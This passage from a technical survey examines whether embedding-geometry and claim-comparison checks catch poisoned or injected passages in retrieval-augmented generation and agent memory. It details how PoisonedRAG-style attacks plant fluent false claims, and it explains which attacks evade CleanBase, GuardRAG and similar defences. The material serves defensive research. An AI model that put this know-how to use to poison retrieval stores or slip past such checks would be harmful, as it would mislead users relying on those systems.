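# Can semantic consistency checks catch injected or irrelevant context in retrieval-augmented generation and agent memory?

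## How retrieved text reaches a model and how it goes wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a store of text and gives them to a language model along with the question to be answered. The store may hold Wikipedia articles, a company's policy manuals, web pages, or notes that an AI agent saved in earlier sessions. Organisations use RAG because a model's training data ends at some date and excludes their private files.

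Anyone who can write to the store a model retrieves from can get text into the model's input. Some retrieved text is irrelevant, some is wrong or out of date, and some was planted by an attacker. One proposed safeguard is the semantic consistency check, which is any test that accepts or rejects retrieved text by how well its meaning fits the question, the other passages or established knowledge. Researchers disagree about how much such checks can catch, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how retrieval systems work.

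### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts each document into passages, because whole documents are hard to compare with a question and may not fit into a prompt. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each.

An encoder, a trained neural network, then turns every passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that stands for the text. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the encoder Contriever-msmarco, which produces 768 numbers per passage. Training teaches an encoder to give similar lists to a question and a text that answers it, but not to judge whether the answer is true.

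When a question comes in, the retriever embeds it too and scores the stored passages against it. The usual score is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v, the dot product, is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every entry of one list doubles the dot product and leaves the cosine where it was. Some systems rank by the raw dot product, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found those systems easier to attack, probably because an attacker can then gain from the length of an embedding as well as its direction.

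The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k; k = 5 is a common setting in research. Software then pastes these passages into a prompt. The technical report of *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt only a few lines long. It instructs the model to act as a helpful assistant, answer concisely from the contexts, and say "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. The passages follow in one block without their scores or sources, so the generator, the model that writes the answer, has only their text to go by.

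An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools such as search or e-mail. Many agents also keep a lasting memory, which adds a writing step before retrieval. The agent condenses something from the current session into a record and saves it. In a later session it retrieves the record, usually by the same similarity ranking, and acts on it. The result may be a sent message or a changed file, whereas a plain RAG system would only produce text. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that look up past questions and solutions in a memory database to guide a new plan. Attacks designed for document stores carried over with minimal changes, because retrieval from memory also depends mainly on similarity to the query. However, they put the planted entries directly into the database, so they didn't test the writing step. When an agent saves a false claim in its own words,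 which is one form of memory poisoning, the problem is different from that of a document somebody else wrote.

### The travel-refund question and five kinds of fault

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant who approves travel refunds, and the retriever returns five passages. The cosines are invented for illustration.

| Passage | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|
| A fluent false rule: the facilities office approves travel refunds | 0.88 |
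| The true rule: the finance office approves them | 0.82 |
| A paraphrase of the true rule | 0.78 |
| A passage on travel that carries an instruction to the assistant | 0.74 |
| A note on parking permits | 0.41 |

Discarding everything that scores below 0.6 removes only the parking note. The false rule ranks first because the attacker wrote it to match the question, whereas a policy manual isn't written with a particular question in mind.

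The parking note is off-topic text, the mildest fault, and anyone who knows the question can spot it. A distractor, such as a passage on who approves travel bookings, is harder to spot because it is close to the subject but doesn't help answer the question. A careful reader can still catch it from the question and the passage alone if they notice that the passage is about bookings rather than refunds.

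False or outdated text can look the same as correct text. If last year's manual named an office that no longer exists, the sentence reads exactly as it did when it was correct, so a reader needs a date, a newer version or outside knowledge to spot the error. A reader also needs such evidence to spot a planted false claim, such as the facilities rule. A planted claim can match an honest mistake word for word, in which case the wording doesn't reveal who wrote it or why.

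Planted instructions, known as prompt injection, are often noticeable. For example, a sentence addressed to the assistant looks out of place in a manual for employees. But Jin and colleagues found that general injection detectors, which often depend on explicit instructions, became much less effective when attackers dropped or reworded the instruction. Detection is also harder because real manuals contain many commands, most of them harmless instructions to staff.

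Papers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Jin and colleagues include *PoisonedRAG*, but Zou and colleagues, who introduced that attack, distinguish it from prompt injection because it plants knowledge without giving instructions. A detection rate for "prompt injection" may therefore cover planted claims in one paper and exclude them in another.

### Counting hits and misses

The error rates of the 0.6 cutoff depend on what the designer counts as bad. If she wants to keep out everything that doesn't belong in the prompt, the bad passages are the parking note, the false rule and the instruction. The cutoff misses two of the three, for a false negative rate of 67%, and removes neither of the two good passages, for a false positive rate of 0%. If she wants to keep out only planted text, the bad passages are the false rule and the instruction. The cutoff misses both, for a false negative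 rate of 100%, and removes one of the three harmless passages, the parking note, for a false positive rate of 33%.

AUROC evaluates a score without fixing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank good items as more suspicious. In an example with two planted passages, one off-topic passage and two good ones, a low cosine counts as suspicious. If the planted and off-topic passages all count as bad, the score orders four of the six bad-good pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67. If only the planted passages count as bad, there are still six pairs, but the score orders only two correctly, for an AUROC of 0.33. Pooling off-topic and planted text into one class can therefore produce a respectable AUROC for a score that does worse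 than chance on the planted text.

Even a low false positive rate can also produce many false alarms when a check scans a whole store. Natural Questions (NQ), a benchmark of real Google searches, has a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. If 500 planted passages were added, a check with a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 2% would catch 400 of them and flag about 54,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged passages would be planted. The same false positive rate would be tolerable for a check that looks only at the top five retrieved passages.

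Those rates measure the check itself, while two others measure the system around it. Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly when nobody has planted anything, so it shows how much a defence harms normal use. For example, a defence might cut attack success from 80% to 20% but also lower clean accuracy from 82% to 74%. When the system doesn't give the attacker's answer, it may still be wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the system gave the attacker's answer on 62% of questions, the correct answer on 27%, and neither on the remaining 11%.

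### The PoisonedRAG experiment

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* picks a question and a false answer to it, and may add five passages per question to the store, but cannot read the store or query the generator. Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a planted passage. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks among the top k for the question. The generation condition is that the generator produces the attacker's answer when it gets the passage as context. Each planted passage therefore has two parts, one that resembles the question and one that contains the false claim. In the simpler version, for an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever, the first part is the question itself.

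Planting the two parts separately showed what each contributes. On NQ, the question alone almost always reached the top five but produced the attacker's answer on only 3% of questions. The false claim alone succeeded on 69%, though fewer than half of those texts reached the top five. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document, 99% of the texts containing only the false claim reached the top five, and the attack succeeded every time. A check for signs of ranking manipulation would have had little to detect in those HotpotQA texts.

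With both parts in place and PaLM 2, a Google model, as the generator, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, a benchmark built on Bing searches and web pages. The stores held between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages, and each figure comes from 100 questions. An operator who watched only everyday answers would have noticed almost nothing, because the retriever returned the simpler version's planted texts for 0.3% of 1,000 untargeted NQ questions, and they changed no answers.

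Those headline figures come from tests in which almost all the text given to the generator was planted, because there were five planted passages and five places to fill. In the technical report, Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. On NQ, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted passage, 76% with two, 84% with three and 100% with five. Even one false passage among four ordinary ones, which is closer to the travel-refund case, was enough for the attack to succeed on about half the questions.

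### Four simple defences

Zou and colleagues tried four defences. Their numbers come from 2023 and 2024 models and are now out of date, but the same ideas recur in later papers.

Perplexity filtering discards text to which a language model assigns low probability, on the assumption that tampered text reads badly. It failed because GPT-4 had written the false claims fluently. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes AUROC values from the original curves of 0.25 on NQ and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, which means that the planted texts looked more natural than the genuine ones. The original paper gives cl100k_base as the model behind its perplexity scores, but cl100k_base is a tokeniser. It cuts text into the units a model reads and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear how the scores were produced. The conclusion has held up anyway. When Zhang and colleagues put a perplexity filter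 in front of the same attack, its success rate went from 62% to 60%.

Paraphrasing the question before retrieval is meant to push planted texts matched to the original wording out of the top five results. When GPT-4 reworded each targeted question five ways, attack success fell from 97% to 87% on NQ, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The effect is modest because a good encoder places a question and its paraphrase close together, so texts near one are also near the other.

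Removing duplicates changed nothing on any of the three benchmarks. The filter compared hashes, digital fingerprints that differ if even one character differs. GPT-4 had written each of the five texts for a question separately, so they made the same false claim in different words and their hashes didn't match.

Retrieving more passages reduced attack success the most. With k = 50, planted text made up about a tenth of the context, and attack success on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%, but the prompt was much longer and costlier. An attacker can partly reverse this drop by planting more passages.

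### How later reruns compare

Later tests on HotpotQA have given results similar to the original. Jin and colleagues report 97% attack success without a defence. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran the attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, and found the attacker's answer in 96 of 100 responses with five planted passages and in 60 of 100 with one. The original 2024 figures were 99% and 54%.

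On NQ, two independent reruns got success rates of around 80% with planted texts written by GPT-4, compared with the 97% Zou and colleagues reported. Mohanty and colleagues put the original planted texts, unmodified, into the full store and measured 79%. They attribute the gap to a different retriever and different generators. Zhang and colleagues ran the original code and got 62% when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both wrote the planted texts and answered. When the stronger GPT-4 wrote the texts, as in the original, success rose to between 79% and 85% depending on the generator. The change of generator can't explain all of the difference, because with GPT-4 answering, Zou and colleagues reported 97% and Zhang and colleagues got 80%. Different questions, prompts and scoring rules probably account for some of it.

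Zhang and colleagues also found that adding five correct texts per targeted question to the store cut attack success on NQ from 62% to 11%, and adding thirty cut it to 3%. However, each added text opened with the targeted question, the same technique that makes the planted texts rank higher. Ordinary documents don't begin that way, and an operator rarely knows which questions an attacker has chosen. The experiment shows that good evidence in the prompt can outweigh bad, but it gives little indication of how often a real store would supply that evidence.

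Most papers count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response. This rule deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In one example from Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* and answered that John Williams did so in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber in ours. String matching counts that as a successful attack. Zou and colleagues checked by hand and found that such cases changed the figures by a few points, for instance from 97% to 92% with GPT-4 on NQ.

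With one planted passage, the gap between responses that contain the attacker's answer and those that endorse it is far wider. Dahal and Xiong had a second language model judge whether each of 100 HotpotQA responses endorsed that answer. Of the 60 responses that contained it, the judge counted only 35 as endorsing it. The judge was unsure about another 9 of the full 100. A likely reason for the gap is that the generator tends to discuss both versions of the answer when both are in the prompt.

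The scoring rule can decide whether a defence appears to work at all. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, which filters retrieved passages and then has the model resolve conflicts among those that remain. By string matching, turning the defence on made the attacker's answer disappear on 20 of 100 questions and newly appear on another 20, so the net effect was zero. Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 responses. Of the 20 disappearances, 16 were real, but only 6 of the 20 new appearances were. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while doubting or rejecting it. Under the judge's rule, TrustRAG reduced endorsed answers from 35 to 11.

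### Six places to look for a signal

None of the four simple defences compared the meanings of different passages. Most later proposals do this or look for evidence outside the passages, and they fall into six families.

| Family | What the check looks at | In the travel-refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Question to passage | Closeness of each passage to the question | Removes the parking note |
| Passage to passage | Passages unusually like, or unlike, one another | The true rule and its paraphrase form a close pair |
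| Claim to claim | Whether statements support or contradict each other | Finance and facilities cannot both be right |
| Answer to answer | Answers the model gives from each passage separately | Two for finance, one for facilities |
| Model signals | A model's own verdict on a passage, or its internal activity while reading | Depends on what the model already holds about the office |
| Provenance | Where a text came from and who could write there | The policy manual against a page that anyone can edit |

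Unlike the other checks, provenance ignores what a passage means. Passage-to-passage comparison can mislead in this example because the two most similar passages are the legitimate ones. It also relies on the attacker planting several similar texts, as *PoisonedRAG* does. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that plants only one text per question, so there is no second planted text to compare it with.

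## First view: poisoned passages can be found by embedding geometry

The case for embedding geometry starts from Zou and colleagues' retrieval and generation conditions. To be retrieved, a planted passage must have an embedding close to the question's. Attackers also usually plant several passages supporting the same answer, because one alone often fails to change the generator's answer. Passages that match one question and support one answer should have similar embeddings. Ordinary documents should be less similar because they come from many writers with different purposes. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity on MS MARCO of 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among harmless ones.

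Supporters favor this view mainly because the signal comes from what the attack needs to work. Even if a planted passage is fluent and free of instructions, it still has to be retrieved and agree with the other planted passages. The defender needs no facts about the subject and no extra calls to a language model.

However, planted passages can be close to the question without being equally close to each other. The angle between two passages is at most the sum of their angles to the question, so if each has cosine c with the question, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1. For c = 0.88, the score of the false rule in the travel-refund example, that minimum is 0.55. Any similarity above the minimum has to come from passages making the same claim in similar words, and some attacks produce much less of it than others.

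### CleanBase: searching the store for cliques

CleanBase, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, scans the whole store before anyone asks a question. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder embeds every document, and the program links each document to the k documents most similar to it, with k = 10. Two documents have a link if either is among the other's ten nearest.
2. The program samples half of the links at random and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their cosines. It then keeps only the links with a cosine above τ = μ + zσ, with z = 2.5.
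3. The program looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents in which every pair has a link. It flags every document in a clique, and the operator deletes them.

Suppose μ is 0.62 and σ is 0.08 in the office assistant's store, so τ is 0.82. Three rewordings of the false facilities rule, with pairwise cosines above 0.9, form a clique, and CleanBase flags all three. The true rule and its paraphrase are also very similar, but they are only a pair, so CleanBase keeps both. If a third handbook repeated the true rule in similar words, CleanBase would flag all three genuine passages.

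The program needs both step 1 and the cutoff in step 2 to avoid flagging many harmless documents. Without the cutoff, it flagged 99.5% of the harmless documents in NQ, because a document with ten links almost always has two neighbours that also link to each other. When Jin and colleagues left out step 1 and applied a much stricter cutoff (z = 6) to all pairs, the program flagged about 26% of the harmless documents in FiQA, a store of 57,638 financial texts.

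### What the error bounds assume

Jin and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). Let n be the number of harmless documents, t the number of targeted questions and m the number of planted texts per question. Let p be the probability that two documents from the store have a cosine above τ, leaving out pairs planted for the same question. Then

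FPR ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^(k(k−1)/2) + (k − 1)λe^λ + C(n + mt − 1, k)·p^k + O(p²),

where λ = mtp, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and O(p²) stands for small leftover terms. The first part covers a harmless document with two neighbours that happen to link to each other. The part with λ covers harmless documents that have planted texts as neighbours, and the part with C covers documents with so many close neighbours that all k places fill up.

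The proof treats the cosine of each pair as an independent random draw, but if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. If two of the cosines are 0.95, the third must be at least 0.805. Triangles of harmless documents are therefore much more common than the independence assumption implies.

The bound is also useful only if p is tiny. Jin and colleagues suggest that p is below 0.01 at z = 2.5 if similarities follow a Gaussian distribution. But with p = 0.01 and 500 planted texts, the λ term alone exceeds 6,000, and an upper bound on a probability is uninformative when it is above 1. For NQ, the C term drops below 1 only when p is under about 1.7 in a million. The true p may be that small, since τ comes from the similarities of nearest neighbours, which are far more alike than random pairs, but the Gaussian argument doesn't establish this.

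One of the paper's experiments counts against the Gaussian assumption. NQ has about 3.6 trillion pairs of documents, and if their similarities followed a Gaussian distribution, only about 3,500 pairs would be more than six standard deviations above the mean. When Jin and colleagues applied that cutoff to all pairs, 2.34 billion links remained, too many for the program to search for cliques. A real store contains many groups of documents on the same subject, which produce far more very similar pairs than a Gaussian predicts, though it may fit typical pairs well.

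The false negative bound is

FNR ≤ 1 − [1 − exp(−M·KL(α‖p))]^6 · (1 − F(τ))³,

where M = n + mt − m, α = (k − m + 2)/M, KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and F(τ) is the share of same-question planted pairs at or below the cutoff. The part in square brackets allows for harmless documents pushing planted ones out of each other's ten nearest. It requires p to be smaller than α, which is about 2.6 in a million on NQ. The cube is there because a clique of three needs three links. If 90% of planted pairs exceed τ and the bracket is close to 1, the bound is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

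The false negative bound holds only for three or more planted texts per question, since two can't form a clique. It also depends on F, which the attacker controls by choosing how alike the texts are. The bound therefore describes how detectable a given attack is, but doesn't guarantee that future attacks will be detected.

### Results by attack

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six stores of 5,183 to 5.4 million documents, against nine attacks not designed to evade it. The percentages below are averages over the six stores unless noted otherwise. The attacker knows the retriever's internals in a "white-box" attack but not in a "black-box" one.

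| Attack | Planted texts | Missed | Missed on NQ | Attack success without and with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | One fixed instruction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 84.5% → 6.3% |
| Context ignoring | Varied orders to disregard other text | 0.3% | 1.2% | 84.8% → 5.2% |
| Fake completion | Varied claims that the task is finished | 0.8% | 1.6% | 75.2% → 7.0% |
| Combined | Both of these devices in each text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.3% → 5.7% |
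| Mixed | A random choice among the last three | 2.0% | 4.6% | 82.0% → 8.2% |
| GASLITEing | A fixed message plus text tuned to many questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.2% → 0.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | The question plus a fluent false claim | 5.7% | 9.6% | 52.7% → 8.3% |
| Phantom | Text that the retriever returns when a trigger appears | 16.5% | 19.9% | 40.2% → 11.5% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Text tuned to the retriever plus a false claim | 34.2% | 72.6% | 58.3% → 29.5% |

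The false positive rate averaged just under 2%, ranging from about 0.1% on the smallest store to 4.0% on HotpotQA. In the paper's headline result, for black-box PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA, CleanBase missed 1% of the planted texts and attack success fell from 97% to 6%. A language model judged whether each response gave the attacker's answer, so a passing mention of that answer shouldn't have counted.

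Some of the perfect scores come from easy tests. The naive attack fills in one template, so its texts for a given question are identical and a simple duplicate filter would catch them. White-box PoisonedRAG is a more informative test because it tunes each text separately to match the question, without trying to make the texts resemble one another. On NQ, CleanBase missed nearly three quarters of those texts, and attack success fell only from 91% to 73%. Similarity to the question is a different signal from similarity among planted passages, and this attack weakened the similarity among passages while tuning them to match the question, even though it wasn't trying to evade detection.

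The results also depend heavily on the encoder. On NQ, CleanBase missed 9.6% of the black-box PoisonedRAG texts with Contriever-msmarco, 41.6% with the original Contriever and 92.6% with ANCE, another common retrieval encoder. An operator without known attacks to test on would have no easy way to tell which encoder to use.

### Looking for clusters among the retrieved passages

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same pattern in the passages retrieved for a single question. It fetches ten passages instead of five, drops near-copies (a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more) and clusters the rest. To choose how close passages must be to share a cluster, it sorts the passages' distances to their nearest neighbours and puts the cutoff in the middle of the largest gap. It then scores each cluster of three or more passages by multiplying its closeness to the question, its compactness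 and the logarithm of its size plus one, and removes the highest-scoring cluster.

In one example, the question was which title the father of goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel won in a football statistics federation's 1992 vote. Five planted passages gave the answer as the world's best defender. Their nearest-neighbour distances ranged from 0.32 to 0.36, and the next distance in the list was 0.61, so the cutoff was 0.49. The five passages formed one cluster, which GuardRAG removed, and the generator correctly answered that the father was voted the best goalkeeper.

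Jiao and colleagues checked how often this pattern holds in 900 cases across three attacks and three benchmarks. In 896 cases, the planted passages were closer on average to each other than to the harmless passages retrieved with them. The other four cases all came from white-box PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO, and white-box PoisonedRAG was also the hardest attack for CleanBase. The clustering step put all the planted passages in one cluster in 862 of the 900 cases.

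The defence built on this pattern worked well against black-box PoisonedRAG. With the older open model Llama-2-13B as the generator and five planted passages per question, attack success fell from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA, from 80% to 2% on NQ and from 87% to 8% on MS MARCO. Unlike CleanBase's figures, these were measured by string matching. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak to use when only a few planted passages are retrieved.

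Kim and colleagues' system, RAGDefender, first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted. For questions that one passage can answer, it splits the passages into two clusters and finds the five most prominent words. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it treats the larger cluster as planted; otherwise, it treats the smaller one as planted. For questions that need several passages, it counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the overall level. It then ranks passages by how strongly they feature in the most similar pairs and removes the estimated number of top-ranked passages.

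RAGDefender cut attack success on NQ from 89% to 2% when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the generator and there were four planted passages for every harmless one. It did much worse inside BlendedRAG, an existing RAG framework, where it cut average attack success across three benchmarks only from 90% to 62% with six planted passages for every harmless one.

For single-passage questions, RAGDefender always removes at least one passage from each answer set, because even the smaller of its two clusters has a member. Kim and colleagues found that this did little harm without an attack. Accuracy on NQ fell by 2% with Gemini and didn't measurably change with the other generators. But each of their NQ and MS MARCO sets contained one passage with the answer and several that were only loosely related, so the correct passage had no similar passage to be grouped with. This also helps explain why the average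 cosine similarity among harmless passages was only 0.309. In a company store where three documents state the same rule, the genuine passages would be much more similar to each other, as planted ones are.

### Unusual closeness to the question

Other defences measure how closely a passage matches the question. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGuard, which is based on the idea that attackers imitate the question's wording, so their passages score higher on similarity than genuine answers do. RAGuard retrieves more passages than the generator needs and removes any whose similarity to the question reaches a high percentile of the scores in a random sample of the store.

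This threshold is too low if, as the definition suggests, the program scores the sampled passages against the same question. Nearly all randomly chosen passages are off-topic, so even their 97.5th percentile score is low. About 67,000 of NQ's passages would reach it, including practically everything the retriever returns, true or false. A better threshold would be based on the scores that genuine answers get on their own questions. In the travel-refund example, it would have to fall between the true rule's score of 0.82 and the false rule's score of 0.88.

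RAGuard also splits each passage in two and measures the perplexity of each half. Cheng and colleagues report that the whole system detects planted texts effectively across five datasets and six attacks, but this result does not show how well the similarity filter works alone. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the generator answers correctly whenever more than half of its passages are harmless. Zou and colleagues' results contradict that assumption, since their attack often succeeded with only one planted passage among five.

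RAGMask tests the match more directly. It masks tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and looks for large changes in the passage's similarity to the question. A large change suggests that the match depends on a few tokens, as expected in text tuned to a retriever. A fluent false claim about the right subject should be harder to detect, because its match with the question is spread over many ordinary words. For example, Zou and colleagues' false claims on HotpotQA rarely needed added text to be retrieved.

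### How planted passages can both cluster and fit poorly

GRADA, a method for reordering retrieved passages, assumes that planted passages resemble the question but fit poorly with the genuine passages retrieved alongside them. It builds a similarity graph and favours passages that are well connected to the rest. This looks like the opposite of the approach in CleanBase and GuardRAG, which treat strong connections as a warning sign.

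Both observations can be true, because planted passages can form a tight group that lies slightly apart from the genuine ones. Jiao and colleagues measured this for black-box PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA. The average distance was 0.35 between planted passages, 0.65 between harmless ones and 0.74 between a planted and a harmless one. In seven of their nine combinations of attack and benchmark, planted passages were farther from harmless ones than harmless ones were from each other. The exceptions were the two versions of PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO, where the planted passages were mixed in with the genuine ones.

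Which signal works depends on how many planted passages the retriever returns. The HotpotQA distances correspond to cosines of roughly 0.94 between planted passages, 0.79 between harmless ones and 0.73 across the two groups. If one of five retrieved passages is planted, its average similarity to the other four is 0.73, against 0.77 for each harmless passage, so a simple connectivity score ranks it last, as GRADA's assumption predicts. If two of the five are planted, each planted passage averages 0.78 and each harmless one 0.76, so the same score ranks the planted passages first. Cluster checks miss small numbers of planted passages because they need at least three to take effect. A pair of planted passages could therefore go undetected by both kinds of check, and a defender doesn't know in advance how many there are.

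### Why most flagged documents are harmless

Scanning a whole store can produce a serious number of false alarms. On NQ, CleanBase flagged about 450 of the 500 texts planted by black-box PoisonedRAG, but with a false positive rate of 1.8%, it also flagged about 48,000 harmless documents, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents were planted.

Before the scan, there is one planted document for every 5,363 harmless ones. A flag multiplies the odds that a document is planted by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, 0.904/0.018, or about 50. That is strong evidence, but it still leaves only one planted document for every 107 harmless ones among those flagged. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be a hundred times lower, around 0.017%. On SciFact, with only 5,183 scientific documents, the same number of planted texts would make up almost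 a tenth of the store, and about 99% of the flags would be right. A small test store can therefore make a check look far more precise than it would be on a large one.

Checks on retrieved passages face a similar problem, spread over many questions. With no planted passages, GuardRAG's cluster step removed an average of 0.8 harmless passages per question. If an attacker targeted one question in a thousand, with five passages each time, the step would remove about 800 harmless passages for every five planted ones. But each user would lose only about one passage, and the documents would stay in the store for the next question.

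### Whether redundancy makes the losses harmless

Jin and colleagues accept that many documents can be wrongly deleted, but argue that other documents usually supply the lost information because large stores contain a lot of repetition. The evidence supports them on ordinary questions. The share of questions for which the retriever found at least one relevant document stayed at 52.2% on NQ and fell from 81.0% to 80.2% on HotpotQA.

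Ordinary questions may not depend on the deleted documents, so Jin and colleagues also wrote questions from documents that detectors had wrongly flagged. Average answer quality across the six stores fell only from 83.4% to 82.8%. This test is weaker than it looks because the sample pooled the mistakes of three detectors, one of which had wrongly flagged 35.9% of NQ. If the sampling was uniform, CleanBase had deleted at most one in twenty of the sampled NQ documents, so even serious damage to the affected answers would barely lower the average. The quality score is a second weakness because it was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and a reference answer. If the reference answer were "The finance office approves travel refunds", the wrong answer "The facilities office approves travel refunds" would probably still score high.

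The reply also has a logical weakness. CleanBase flags harmless documents because they closely resemble others, and it deletes the whole clique instead of keeping one member. A fact stated in those documents survives only if another document words it differently enough to fall outside the clique. Such a document is likely to exist in an encyclopedia, but much less likely in a company store, where departments copy approved wording from one another. Similar documents also aren't always redundant. Safety sheets for two strengths of the same chemical may differ in a single number, and deleting both loses two facts.

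Keeping one document from each clique would preserve the facts, but it would also leave one planted passage for each targeted question, which is often enough for the attack to succeed.

GuardRAG can remove genuine evidence when that evidence forms a cluster. When the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, the retriever returned five planted passages naming Montgomery County, four genuine ones about Lehigh County and an advertisement for apartments. The clustering step grouped the planted and genuine passages together, and GuardRAG removed all nine. With only the advertisement left, the generator still gave the right answer, presumably from its training. In a test without any attack, Jiao and colleagues then added paraphrases of correct passages to the retrieved set. GuardRAG removed 36% of the harmless passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

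## Second view: compare what the passages claim

The true finance rule and the false facilities rule differ by one word, so their embeddings are probably close. Advocates of claim comparison take this as a sign that embeddings mainly capture a text's topic. They would have a program extract each passage's claim or answer and test whether these support or contradict one another.

The usual tool is natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts and estimates how likely the first is to support the second, contradict it, or do neither. A good model should label the two refund rules a contradiction.

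In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that the attacker's goal creates a detectable disagreement, because a passage planted to produce a particular wrong answer has to lead to a different answer than the genuine passages do. One planted passage is enough to cause this disagreement, whereas a cluster check needs several. A passage that contains an instruction instead of a false claim also causes it, as long as the instruction changes the answer.

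### Voting on separate answers

In ordinary RAG, all the passages share one prompt, so a single planted instruction can change how the model treats the other passages. RobustRAG (*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having the model answer the question from one passage at a time, or reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer based on it. RobustRAG then combines the answers, limiting how much any one counts.

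For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. Suppose ten passages produce eight answers for the finance office, one for the facilities office and one "I don't know". The finance office leads by a margin of 7. Each time an attacker replaces a passage, the finance office can lose one vote and the facilities office can gain one, so the margin falls by at most 2. After three replacements, the finance office still leads by at least 5 to 4, but a fourth could put the facilities office ahead by 5 to 4. In general, r replacements can't change the result if the margin is greater than 2r.

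This is a certificate, a proof that holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. Xiang and colleagues mostly study an attacker who adds passages, each pushing out the lowest-ranked one. For r added passages, the program counts the votes of the top k − r genuine passages and requires a margin greater than r. In the example, if the two passages that didn't favour finance ranked last, even four added passages would leave 6 genuine votes to 0, so the result would be safe.

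Free-text answers are harder to count because "the finance office" and "Finance approves them" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps a keyword if the count reaches 0.2n or 3, whichever is lower, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. The model then answers the question using only these keywords.

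With one planted passage and nine genuine ones, all giving answers, the threshold is 2. Words that appear in at least two genuine answers are always kept and words that appear in none are always dropped, so the attacker controls only whether words that appear in exactly one are kept. To certify a question, the program has the model answer from every possible combination of those words and takes the worst result as the guarantee. If there are more than 15 such words, it does not certify the question.

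Keywords lose much of the content of a long answer, so Xiang and colleagues also offer a version that chooses the answer one token at a time. At each step, it adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate prompts and picks the leading token if it is far enough ahead. Otherwise, it picks the token the model would have chosen without retrieval. Each planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, which makes a similar proof possible.

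### How much the certificate covers

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted, using 100 questions from each question-answering benchmark. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, a benchmark of news questions, Mistral-7B answered 81% of questions correctly without an attack, and the certificate covered 71%. On NQ, with free-text answers and the keyword method, accuracy without an attack was 61%, but the certificate covered only 26%.

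The measured results on NQ were much better than the certified ones. Attack success fell from 85% to 11% for planted instructions and from 37% to 12% for planted false claims, while accuracy stayed above 60%. The certified figure is low partly because it covers the worst possible text, and the tested attacks may have been much weaker than that. The models were small and from 2023, but the proof doesn't depend on their age.

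The keyword threshold becomes a weakness when few passages are useful. If only three genuine passages and the planted one produce answers, 0.2n is 0.8, so every keyword passes, including the attacker's. This could happen often, since Shen and colleagues found the correct answer verbatim in an average of only 31% of their Google results for an NQ question, and 19% for a question from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark.

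Isolation also prevents the model from combining passages. To answer "Who heads the office that approves travel refunds?", it may need one passage that names the office and another that names its head. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting questions that need several passages into parts. Isolation also makes long answers worse. When Llama-2-7B wrote biographies with no attack, the keyword method lowered their quality score from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100.

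### Choosing the largest consistent set

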